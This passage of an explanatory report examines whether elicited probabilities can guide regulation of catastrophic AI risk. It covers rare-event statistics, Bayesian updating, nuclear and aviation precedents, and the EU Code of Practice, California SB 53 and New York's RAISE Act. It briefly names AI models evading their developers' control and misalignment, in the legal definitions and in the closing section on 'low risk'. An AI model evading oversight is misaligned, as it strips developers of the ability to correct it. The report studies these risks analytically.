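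Only a comparison with real results can show that an estimate is wrong, and a trial can supply those results for a single component. An analyst who had used 27% for novices' success with language models could replace it with about 5%, which would cut the estimated risk by four-fifths if nothing else changed. The other components would remain just as uncertain. For example, Righetti's range for how many science graduates would attempt an attack spans a factor of 100, and no laboratory trial can narrow it.

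Such a trial tests the experts better if they register their predictions first. The workshop paper mentions registering risk thresholds in advance, and the Active Site survey shows why it helps to register forecasts too. Without the recorded 12% and 27%, many of the forecasters might have remembered expecting something close to the actual result. SaferAI plans to register predictions before cybersecurity trials, which would extend this check to the kind of estimate its own models use.

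Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping a list of each model's assumptions between trials, with the evidence for each and how confident the modellers are in it. Workshop participants generally thought that important news, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, should prompt updates in addition to scheduled ones. The virology score of April 2025 was such news, and organisers could have asked the people who had said 1.5% on that condition whether they still believed it.

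## Can elicited probabilities replace missing frequency data?

Trials and attack statistics can correct parts of an AI risk model, but most of its figures are based on expert judgment. Whether that judgment can replace frequency data depends on what information the data would provide.

A car insurer can set a driver's premium using data on thousands of similar drivers (a reference class). Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that a different choice of past data might change the insurer's estimate by about 20%, which is good enough for insurance. Errors also shrink as data accumulate. If 25 out of 100 recorded break-in attempts succeed, the true rate is probably within 9 percentage points of 25%, but with 2,500 successes out of 10,000, it is probably within 1 point. The insurer can also soon tell from its claims if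 it still has the rate wrong.

Experts can propose a reference class, as Righetti did with attempts to assassinate American presidents, but people can reasonably disagree about how well it fits.

Asking more experts doesn't reduce error the way counting more events does. The average of the Delphi panel's 84 answers on weapons and cyberattacks had a confidence interval about 12 points wide. Asking 8,400 similar experts would have narrowed it to about 1 point without adding any knowledge about attackers.

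Analysts can correct their estimates more easily when the events they are estimating happen often. Ransomware attacks are frequent, so yearly losses can at least expose a very bad estimate, but catastrophes are rare and provide far less data to check estimates against.

### The arithmetic of rare events

The 2025 survey of biological risk gave a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. Suppose that one of these figures is the true chance in every year, and that ten years pass without an epidemic. The probability of ten such years is

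0.997¹⁰ = 0.97 at 0.3% a year,

0.985¹⁰ = 0.86 at 1.5% a year.

Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio of 1.13, which measures how strongly the quiet decade favours the lower figure. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 53%. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 20, which is fairly strong evidence, would take about 247 years without an epidemic. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by five to one, enough to cancel the evidence from 133 quiet years.

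Statisticians have a shortcut for cases where nothing has happened yet, called the rule of three. After n trials without an event, they look for the highest probability p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 200 years without an event, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.5% on the annual probability. Lowering that limit to 0.3% takes 1,000 years without an event. After ten years, the rule gives 30%, slightly above the exact limit of 26%.

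The 200 reactor-years behind the *Reactor Safety Study* gave the same limit of 1.5%, but they accumulated in fewer than 200 calendar years because many reactors were running at once. For a global catastrophe, there is only one world to observe, so each calendar year adds a single trial. The trials also differ, since a year with the AI of 2023 reveals little about a year with the AI of 2030.

Paté-Cornell's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* recommends using near misses and other early warnings as data. Suppose there were 40 near misses in the ten years without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe is below 3/40, or 7.5%. At four near misses a year, the rate of catastrophes is then below 0.3 a year, the same limit we already had from the ten years without one. The count alone therefore adds nothing, but near misses help if investigators can find out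 how close each one came to catastrophe, which takes expert judgement.

### Belief as a starting point

Nuclear risk analysts have worked with little frequency data for decades, and many of them use Bayesian statistics. Touzet and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. The analyst treats an expert's probability as a degree of belief, called the prior, and updates it as evidence arrives.

The invented expert's answers fitted a beta distribution with α = 4 and β = 8, which has a mean of 33%. The analyst updates it by adding each observed success to α and each failure to β, so the expert's belief counts for as much as 12 observed attempts, four of them successful. If there are then six successes in 40 trial attempts, the mean falls to 10/52, or 19%. With 60 successes in 400 attempts, it would fall to 15.5%, and the expert's original opinion would hardly affect the result.

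Overconfidence slows this correction. With α = 40 and β = 80, her mean would still have started at 33%, but the 40 attempts would have lowered it only to 29%.

For a catastrophe, updating the elicited probability on observed data barely changes it. A beta prior with α = 1 and β = 332 has a mean of 0.30% a year, and ten years without a catastrophe reduce it to 0.29%. The mathematics is equally valid for a malware step. But an elicited success rate for that step can serve as a placeholder until better evidence arrives, while there may never be enough evidence to replace an elicited chance of catastrophe.

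### Why not wait for the data?

In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, Apostolakis (2003) defends putting numbers on rare accidents because people have to decide what to do about a catastrophe before it happens. Apostolakis, an MIT professor who advised the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactor safety, answers critics who say that such probabilities can't be realistically calculated. He replies that highly reliable systems produce few failures to count, and that nobody should want more. The uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it. Lohn would ask for more than a single probability but agrees that expert judgement may be the best evidence available.

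Apostolakis adds that traditional safety engineering also relies on probabilities but leaves them unstated. Engineers add a backup pump because they think the first one might fail, without working out how likely that is or how much the backup helps. Before the *Reactor Safety Study*, nuclear experts believed that severe damage to a reactor core was extremely unlikely and would always be catastrophic. The study estimated one such event every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, much more often than they had expected, and found that the consequences would often be less severe.

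Quantifying risk also helped engineers decide what to fix. A traditional review of the space shuttle's auxiliary power units had identified 313 ways they could fail and put 106 on a list of critical items. A quantitative assessment found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the chance that these units would cause the loss of the crew or vehicle. Two of the 20 were missing from the critical list.

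A government that refuses to use a probability still acts as if it had one. In the invented example of the $10 billion cyberattack, monitoring was worth its price if the chance of an attack was above 4%, so a government that cares only about expected losses and decides against monitoring is acting as if the chance were lower. Leaving out the probability therefore doesn't make the decision more objective. But this argument doesn't show that a panel's estimate of 6% is any better than the minister's own guess.

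### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor, who write about the limits of AI prediction, think estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. But they argue that a government that restricts what people can do has to justify itself to those who disagree, and that forecasters can't supply the justification.

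A forecaster could convince a sceptic with a reference class or a well-tested theory. Scientists have both for asteroids. They can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how big an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither for extinction from AI. They argue that we can learn nothing from past animal extinctions or industrial revolutions about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters must therefore rely on their own judgement, and their judgements differed widely in the 2022 tournament on existential risk.

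A good track record on other questions would not show that a forecaster estimates tiny risks accurately, because ordinary scores hardly penalise exaggerating them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. The first always reports it, and so does the second, except that the second never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing reliably that the first is better would take around 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

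These huge numbers depend partly on the design of the test. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Even 1,000 is far more than anyone could ask about AI catastrophes, so the objection still applies to them, but exaggerated tail risks are detectable in some fields.

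Figures that are much too low are easier to expose. Apostolakis discusses old studies that put the chance of losing a space shuttle as low as one in 100,000 flights. By 2003 NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. At the old figure, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. A later assessment had put the chance of a loss between one in 230 and one in 76 per flight, which would have made two or more losses 9 to 44% likely.

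Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the AI risk estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. But who has the burden of proof isn't evidence about the size of the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied in the comments that the policies should also help if the risk is high, which seems right, since we can't know that the risk is small if we don't know its probability.

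### Can anyone validate a risk assessment?

Some safety engineers doubt quantitative risk assessment in general, not only its use for AI. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) conclude that its total risk figures aren't accurate enough to support the decisions people base on them. They point out that if an assessment predicts one accident in a million years, a plant's 40 years without an accident are negligible evidence that the prediction was right.

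Their main evidence comes from exercises in which several teams assessed the same industrial plant using the same source data. The teams' estimates of the probability that a gas release would kill civilians often differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and sometimes by a factor of a million. When two estimates differ that much, at least one must be far from the truth. Because the teams could choose their own methods, the exercises show how much the results depend on the analyst who builds the model, even before experts disagree about its inputs.

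Other reviews are also discouraging. *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011) concludes that quantitative risk assessments generally don't meet the criteria for reliability and validity, though they can under certain conditions. *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) notes that industries have used quantitative risk analysis much more than researchers have studied its validity.

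Rae and colleagues still think that a well-done assessment probably helps people design safer systems, though nobody has properly tested this against cheaper methods. They don't recommend dropping the numbers, because assessments without them have many of the same flaws. An assessment can be useful even when its estimate of the total risk is wrong. For example, Apostolakis describes an assessment of a chemical weapons incinerator in Tooele, which showed that vapour could build up and ignite in a furnace airlock. The engineers added a vent, which was sensible whether or not the calculated risk was accurate.

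### Do the objections apply to scenarios built from steps?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about extinction, so their argument doesn't automatically apply to a model of ransomware. Splitting a risk into steps answers some objections and makes others worse:

| Objection | Estimate of a whole catastrophe | Step-by-step scenario |
|---|---|---|
| There is no reference class | Applies almost fully | Weaker for familiar steps, such as phishing |
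| Nobody can measure the forecaster's skill | Applies almost fully | Weaker for steps that often succeed |
| Critics can't examine the reasoning | Applies unless the experts explain it in detail | Weaker, because critics can dispute each step |
| Different analysts would build different models | Applies less, because experts needn't share a model | Applies strongly |
| The model may omit the most likely route | Experts can allow for this privately | Applies strongly |

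The rarity of an outcome matters as much as whether the analyst breaks it into steps. For ransomware, data exist on the total damage and on some of the steps. For an epidemic, trials can test the laboratory work, but the later steps are almost as hard to observe as the epidemic itself.

Jackson and colleagues partly address the problem of different analysts by suggesting that several models of the same risk be built and compared. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but rank two defences the same way by how much damage they prevent, which could be all a defender needs to know. Matching rankings are encouraging only if the models really are different, because teams that copy one another's assumptions will also produce them.

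The possibility of a missing route is harder to deal with. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no model can calculate the probability that it is itself wrong. Suppose a scenario model gives a risk of 0.1% a year. The analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that it leaves out the main route to disaster, in which case the true risk would be 5%. Her overall estimate is then

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%.

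Nearly three-quarters of this comes from her guess about what the model leaves out, however carefully she has estimated the steps.

### Which steps can data replace?

In practice, risk models like that of Murray and colleagues mix counts with beliefs, and the mixture differs from one factor to the next:

| Factor | Data that can inform it | What experts still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Number of capable attackers | Education statistics, records of known gangs | How many more people AI will make capable |
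| Attempts per attacker | Incident reports | How many attempts fail or go unnoticed |
| Success at a technical step | Trials with and without AI, tests on simulated networks | Whether the results carry over to real attacks |
| Damage per success | Ransom payments, insurance claims | Losses larger than any so far |
| Intent | Past plots, AI companies' usage logs | How many capable people would try |

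Some of these judgements are needed only because the tests are poor. Jackson and colleagues describe expert elicitation as partly a way to compensate for evaluations that don't resemble real attacks. More realistic tests, such as the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses, could replace some of these judgements. Jackson and colleagues also note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to start from, so better tests should improve the remaining judgements too.

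Estimates of intent will probably continue to rely on judgement. Righetti's central estimates without AI imply that people capable of starting an epidemic attempt it about 0.008 times a year, or about once every 120 years. That rate is too low to measure by observing attempts. Past plots by people without the skills offer some guidance, as do logs of what people ask AI models to do. But a plotter can use a model that keeps no logs, and most people who ask alarming questions never intend to hurt anyone.

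One poorly known input can limit how much data on the others help. Suppose an estimate of willingness to attack could be ten times too high or too low, while three other inputs could each be off by a factor of two. If the errors are unrelated, the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 13. Measuring the three other inputs perfectly would reduce this only to 10. Narrowing the uncertainty about willingness to a factor of three would reduce it to about 5, even with no better data on the other inputs.

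### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear analysts rely on expert judgement too, but they combine it with records of failed pumps and valves. Rae and colleagues cite studies in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared reliability estimates with operating experience and used the results in larger assessments. The chance of a meltdown remains hard to check, but many of the figures used to calculate it are based on more than opinion, unlike most estimates of attackers' success with AI. Attackers, unlike pumps, may also change their behaviour when defences improve.

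Apostolakis, though enthusiastic about nuclear risk assessments, listed several things they handled badly or left out, including crews' mistakes during an accident, an organisation's attitude to safety, and failures of digital software. He praised analysts for refusing to give software a failure rate based on dubious assumptions, and preferred to rely on extensive testing and on using several different programs. AI risk modellers can't leave out software and human behaviour, because their scenarios consist mostly of these. Their task is easier in one respect, because they need to know how often people succeed with the software, and a trial can sometimes measure that. But they have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's pump and valve records for estimating who will try.

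## Can these figures support regulatory decisions on general-purpose AI?

Regulators have to make decisions about AI long before anyone has records like the nuclear industry's. The European Union, California and New York already require the largest AI developers to assess catastrophic risks, but none requires them to express those risks as numbers. A developer may offer an elicited probability as evidence, and a regulator may give it some weight, but none of these laws sets a probability above which releasing a model becomes illegal.

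### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil them. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may also demonstrate compliance in other ways. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding information, obtaining access to models or having models recalled.

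The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For each risk, the company develops scenarios, models how the harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be purely verbal, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, or numerical, such as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. Expert panels are one of several suggested sources of information, along with web searches and market analyses.

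The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has written and justified itself. For the four listed risks, it must define tiers in terms of what a model can do, and it may add risk estimates. It must also include a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company may not release the model until it has reduced the risk. A release can therefore depend on a rating such as "moderate", which the company defines.

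The Code could still make numerical estimates compulsory, because signatories must use risk estimation methods that are at least "state of the art". The glossary defines this as going beyond best practice, and a regulator could argue that structured elicitation now qualifies. But Jackson and colleagues report that nobody agrees on what the state of the art is. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that most risk management standards for AI predate general-purpose models. For now, a company could probably defend a verbal estimate instead of a numerical one.

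### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The state law *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The law sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk, so one developer could draw the line at one in 100 and another at one in 100,000.

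SaferAI's cyber models fit this definition poorly. They add up many attacks by human criminals, so 10,000 ransomware attacks costing $200,000 each would count as $2 billion in damage, although no single incident would come near $1 billion. A gang that directs the AI closely also provides human oversight, which would probably put its attacks outside the definition. Righetti's epidemic model fits better, but it counts only epidemics with at least 10,000 deaths, so it leaves out many smaller attacks that the law covers.

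The law also settles part of the argument about baselines. It excludes harm from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the kind of broad, adaptable model that the law covers). A developer can therefore argue that a textbook contains the same instructions, but not that a rival's chatbot would have given them.

The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model reaches one. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new frontier model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes the law as requiring measurable risk thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards, but the actual requirements are weaker because developers choose their own thresholds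 and responses.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Jackson and colleagues explain that it requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks for severe harms, such as automated crime and AI-assisted bioweapons, and to report critical safety incidents. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. For risk modellers, the incident reports may be more useful than the frameworks, because they begin to supply the missing frequency data.

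### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on harm, such as a 1% yearly chance of an incident that kills more than 50 people. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do before its developer must act. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that risk thresholds are the more principled of the two but that risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the direct basis for release decisions. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing most decisions on capabilities.

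Suppose a regulator will accept a 1% yearly chance of such an incident. A panel puts the chance at 0.2% if the best model can solve a one-hour hacking puzzle, 0.6% for a two-hour puzzle and 1.5% for a four-hour puzzle. The regulator could then require new safeguards for any model that solves puzzles harder than the two-hour one. The regulator needs the panel only once, and every developer knows the rule in advance. But the rule can go out of date even if the models don't change. If twice as many criminals took up hacking, the risk at the two-hour level would rise to about 1.2%, above the limit.

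Companies have mostly written capability thresholds without this step. *Toward Risk Thresholds* criticises these thresholds for relying on words such as "meaningful" and "significant", often without a clear baseline. A few companies have used numbers. The AI developer Magic included a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and OpenAI proposed a doubling of an attacker's productivity in an early version of its framework but later dropped it. Both measure uplift, the help a model gives an attacker, rather than expected harm.

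### One failure in a billion flight hours

Under American and European aviation guidance, any failure condition that would be catastrophic for an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems, which is one per ten million flight hours. Regulators divided that rate equally among the 100 or so potentially catastrophic failure conditions they assumed an aircraft had.

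No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours. Even 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 333 years. Engineers instead measure how often individual components fail and combine the rates in fault trees. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophe. For software, regulators rely on strict development and testing standards instead of a failure rate.

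This evidence is weaker when it depends on how people behave. Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly if an automatic control system on the 737 MAX pushed the nose down by mistake. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including aviation and nuclear power, combine probabilities with fixed rules of this kind. AI developers have no equivalent of the single-failure rule, because they can't prove that a model will never help someone build a weapon. A regulator that copied only the numerical limit would lack the component data and design rules that make the limit credible in aviation.

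### How nuclear regulators use experts

Nuclear regulation is a better precedent for expert panels. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (1996), written for radioactive waste disposal, accepts expert judgement where nobody can reasonably obtain the data. It describes nine steps, from defining the objectives and choosing the experts to combining and documenting their answers. The experts should hold a range of views, declare conflicts of interest and be willing to have their names published with their judgements.

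The Commission's guidance on earthquake hazards adds peer review during the study. In the more demanding studies, independent reviewers follow the work from the planning stage, so they can object to a poor choice of experts before it affects the results. They review both the technical arguments and how the organisers run the panel.

In the 1990s, one of these panels, made up of ten specialists, estimated the chance that a volcanic eruption would break through the proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Their combined mean was about 1.5 in 100 million a year, with a 90% range from about 0.05 to 5 in 100 million. Under the rules for the site, the US Department of Energy could ignore events with a yearly chance below one in 100 million, a threshold that fell within the panel's range. The mean was slightly above the threshold, so the Department included eruptions in its safety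 analysis. Exceeding the threshold required more analysis but did not rule out the site, so an error in the panel's figure would have had fairly minor consequences.

For changes to operating reactors, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires companies to compare the mean of the risk distribution with the limits in its Regulatory Guide 1.174, so they can't switch to the median if the mean is too high. The Commission also considers safety margins and backup systems instead of deciding on the number alone. The AI laws have no such rules for expert panels or for combining their answers.

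### A network for tracking thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds* proposes a way to keep AI risk estimates up to date after a regulator has set a threshold. Modellers split the written threshold into variables and connect them in a Bayesian network. Benchmark results, attack reports and expert estimates supply the probabilities. The final variable might have four states, from "low" to "intolerable", and the probabilities of these states change as new evidence arrives.

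A small invented network for phishing shows how this works. The paper cites an experiment in which a fully automated AI system got 54% of its targets to click on a link, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose that email filters let half of all phishing messages through and that one message in ten is as good as the AI system's. The chance that a message gets a click is then

0.5 × (0.1 × 54% + 0.9 × 12%) = 8.1%.

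If a new model raises the share of expert-quality messages to 60%, the chance rises to 18.6%. If better filters then let only a fifth of messages through, it falls to 7.4%. If a regulator set a limit of 10%, the new model would push the risk over the limit and the filters would bring it back under.

The network can also work backwards from a result to its likely causes. A click has a 33% chance of coming from an expert-quality message before the new model, and an 87% chance afterwards. Investigators could use a change like this to decide which development to study first.

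Using a network still requires judgement about what to tolerate. The paper's sample threshold includes a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", so someone has to decide what counts as dramatic. If the network gives a 12% chance that the risk is intolerable, the regulator has to decide whether 12% is too high. According to the paper, defining intolerable risk is a matter for society, and no standard method yet exists for turning test results into probabilities.

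### Ranking safeguards

Elicited figures are most useful for comparing safeguards against the same harm, because many errors cancel out. Suppose one safeguard halves the success rate of a gang's malware and another cuts its phishing success rate by a fifth. The first prevents more damage whether there are 100 gangs or 1,000, and whether an attack costs its victim $50,000 or $500,000. A panel could be badly wrong about both numbers and still rank the safeguards correctly.

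However, a missing route can reverse the ranking. If 70% of successful attacks begin with phishing but then use stolen passwords instead of malware, the malware safeguard prevents only 15% of attacks, compared with 20% for the phishing safeguard. Rankings also become less reliable when the safeguards address different harms. Choosing between fewer ransomware attacks and a lower chance of an epidemic depends on the absolute size of each risk, which is much harder to estimate.

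Jackson and colleagues suggest that a lower bound on risk may be good enough for setting priorities, while enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound. SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but this matters less for setting priorities because a ranking doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A regulator should still check that the ranking stays the same with different experts and a different scenario structure.

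### Triggering further tests

A decision to run more tests can also tolerate a large error, because an unnecessary test costs far less than a catastrophe. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a new model will contribute to an incident as large as those in California's law during its first year on the market. They answer 0.05%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 1% and 6%. Another test would cost $1 million, and its results would let the developer prevent half of the incident's $1 billion loss. The test is worth its cost if the chance of an incident is above 0.2%.

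The panel's mean is 1.53%, its median is 0.4% and its logarithmic pool is 0.48%. All three justify the trial, so the regulator doesn't need to decide which pooling rule is best.

A low figure is a poor reason for a company to cancel tests it would otherwise run, because the scenarios it leaves out might raise the total above 0.2%. The EU Code already requires lighter tests at points based on measures such as time or computing power, and an elicited figure could be used alongside these triggers.

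### Permitting or barring a release

Now suppose that a law bars any model with more than a 1% chance of contributing to such an incident in its first year. The same five answers lead to different decisions depending on how the regulator combines them:

| Summary of the panel | Estimate | Limit of 1% | Limit with a threefold safety margin (0.33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.53% | Bar | Bar |
| Trimmed mean | 0.53% | Permit | Bar |
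| Logarithmic pool | 0.48% | Permit | Bar |
| Median | 0.40% | Permit | Bar |

A regulator using the mean would bar the release only because of the expert who said 6%. If she had said 3%, the mean would have been 0.93% and the regulator would have permitted the release. A decision worth billions of dollars could therefore depend on whether one expert says 3% or 6%, and nobody can show from past catastrophes which estimate is better.

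A safety margin can make the pooling rule matter less. With a threefold margin, all four summaries bar the release. But if the true chance is 0.4%, the regulator will keep a model off the market even though its risk is less than half the legal limit. People would also dispute the size of the margin. A twofold margin would put the limit at 0.5%, between the logarithmic pool and the trimmed mean, so the decision would again depend on the pooling rule.

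Figures based on a limited set of scenarios also leave out part of the risk. If the scenarios cover only a third of the total, an estimate of 0.4% corresponds to a total risk of 1.2%, which is over the limit. Nobody knows the real share, so an estimate above the limit can justify barring a release, but an estimate below it can't justify permitting one.

When a panel's estimates fall on both sides of the limit, a restricted release is often more sensible than full approval or refusal. The Code's examples of safeguards include giving access only to vetted users at first and widening it as monitoring results come in. The regulator could permit full release only if even the highest estimates backed by sound reasons are below the limit, and allow restricted access while tests address the concerns behind those estimates. This still relies on judgement, but it doesn't treat the difference between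 0.93% and 1.53% as meaningful.

### Who chooses the experts?

A company that assembles its own panel can change the result through its choice of experts, even if the pooling rule stays the same. If it replaced the expert who said 6% with one who said 0.4%, the mean would fall from 1.53% to 0.41%. This could happen even if every expert answered honestly and the company sincerely thought the new one was better qualified. The EU Code generally requires independent outsiders to take part in testing models, but it has no similar requirement for the experts who estimate the risk.

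Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants warned against letting an organisation both work for a developer and audit it. Their paper suggests assigning evaluators at random, which would make it harder for a company to pick a sympathetic one. Gabriel Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the risk.

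Registering the method before the panel meets would prevent some of the remaining manipulation. The organisers could submit the scenarios, the experts' names, the pooling rule and the safety margin to the regulator, then report every answer. This would take little effort, and the regulator could see whether a company had run three panels and published the most reassuring one.

Full public disclosure is harder, because a detailed attack scenario could help attackers. Workshop participants favoured publishing general findings and giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. They also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a risk in good faith before they have fixed it, since a company that fears a lawsuit may avoid recording the risk.

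Some participants liked the idea of an international body that would compare independent risk models, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does with climate models. But they noted that the panel's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer lower estimates. An AI body would face similar pressure from governments and developers.

### Would the figures survive a legal challenge?

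If a regulator kept a company off the market, the company would have good reason to sue, and it could quote SaferAI's own warning about the numbers. It could also ask why the regulator had used the mean, or why five people's opinions should outweigh the company's own tests. A regulator that had followed a published procedure would have better answers than one that had chosen its method after seeing the estimates.

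An agency can also lose in court because it has no figure for a risk. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a stricter limit on benzene in workplaces because the safety agency hadn't shown that the existing limit left workers facing a significant risk. Under the leading opinion, the agency didn't need a precise estimate and could err on the side of caution. A one in a billion chance of death clearly wouldn't be significant, according to the opinion, but a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance significant. The ruling concerned one workplace safety law, but it shows that courts can accept rough estimates and still expect an agency to show that a risk is large enough to matter.

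California's law may discourage companies from giving numbers. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and critics can challenge a figure such as 0.1% more easily than the word "low". The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A registered method and a full record of the experts' reasons would help a company show good faith, and regulators could encourage companies to publish numbers by confirming this in advance.

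### What does "low risk" mean?

Suppose a developer reports that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, as distinct from criminals misusing it. An outside evaluator reviews the report, and its best guess is also that the risk is low. But it finds the evidence too weak to rule out misalignment and doubts that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

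Suppose also that the evaluator agrees mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, and less because of the developer's safeguards or training. That reason will weaken as the models improve, so a regulator couldn't safely apply the same conclusion to the next model. The EU Code deals with this by requiring companies to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. Here, an obvious condition would be a model reaching a certain level of capability.

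The developer might also show the evaluator examples that it left out of the public report, and these might reveal weaker monitoring than the public evidence suggested. An outside panel that had read only the public report might then give a lower estimate than the evaluator, and with more confidence. Experts therefore need access to the evidence as well as independence.

The word "low" also leaves it unclear how closely the evaluator and the developer agree, since one could reasonably use it to mean a chance of one in 100 and the other one in 100,000. If each gave a range and the reasons for it, readers could see whether they agreed, and a regulator could ask what evidence would raise either estimate above a limit.

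Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. If every insurer priced the same scenario, a regulator could see how far the estimates differed before relying on any of them. The exercise would mainly help estimate damage, because insurers have no better record than anyone else of how often such disasters happen.
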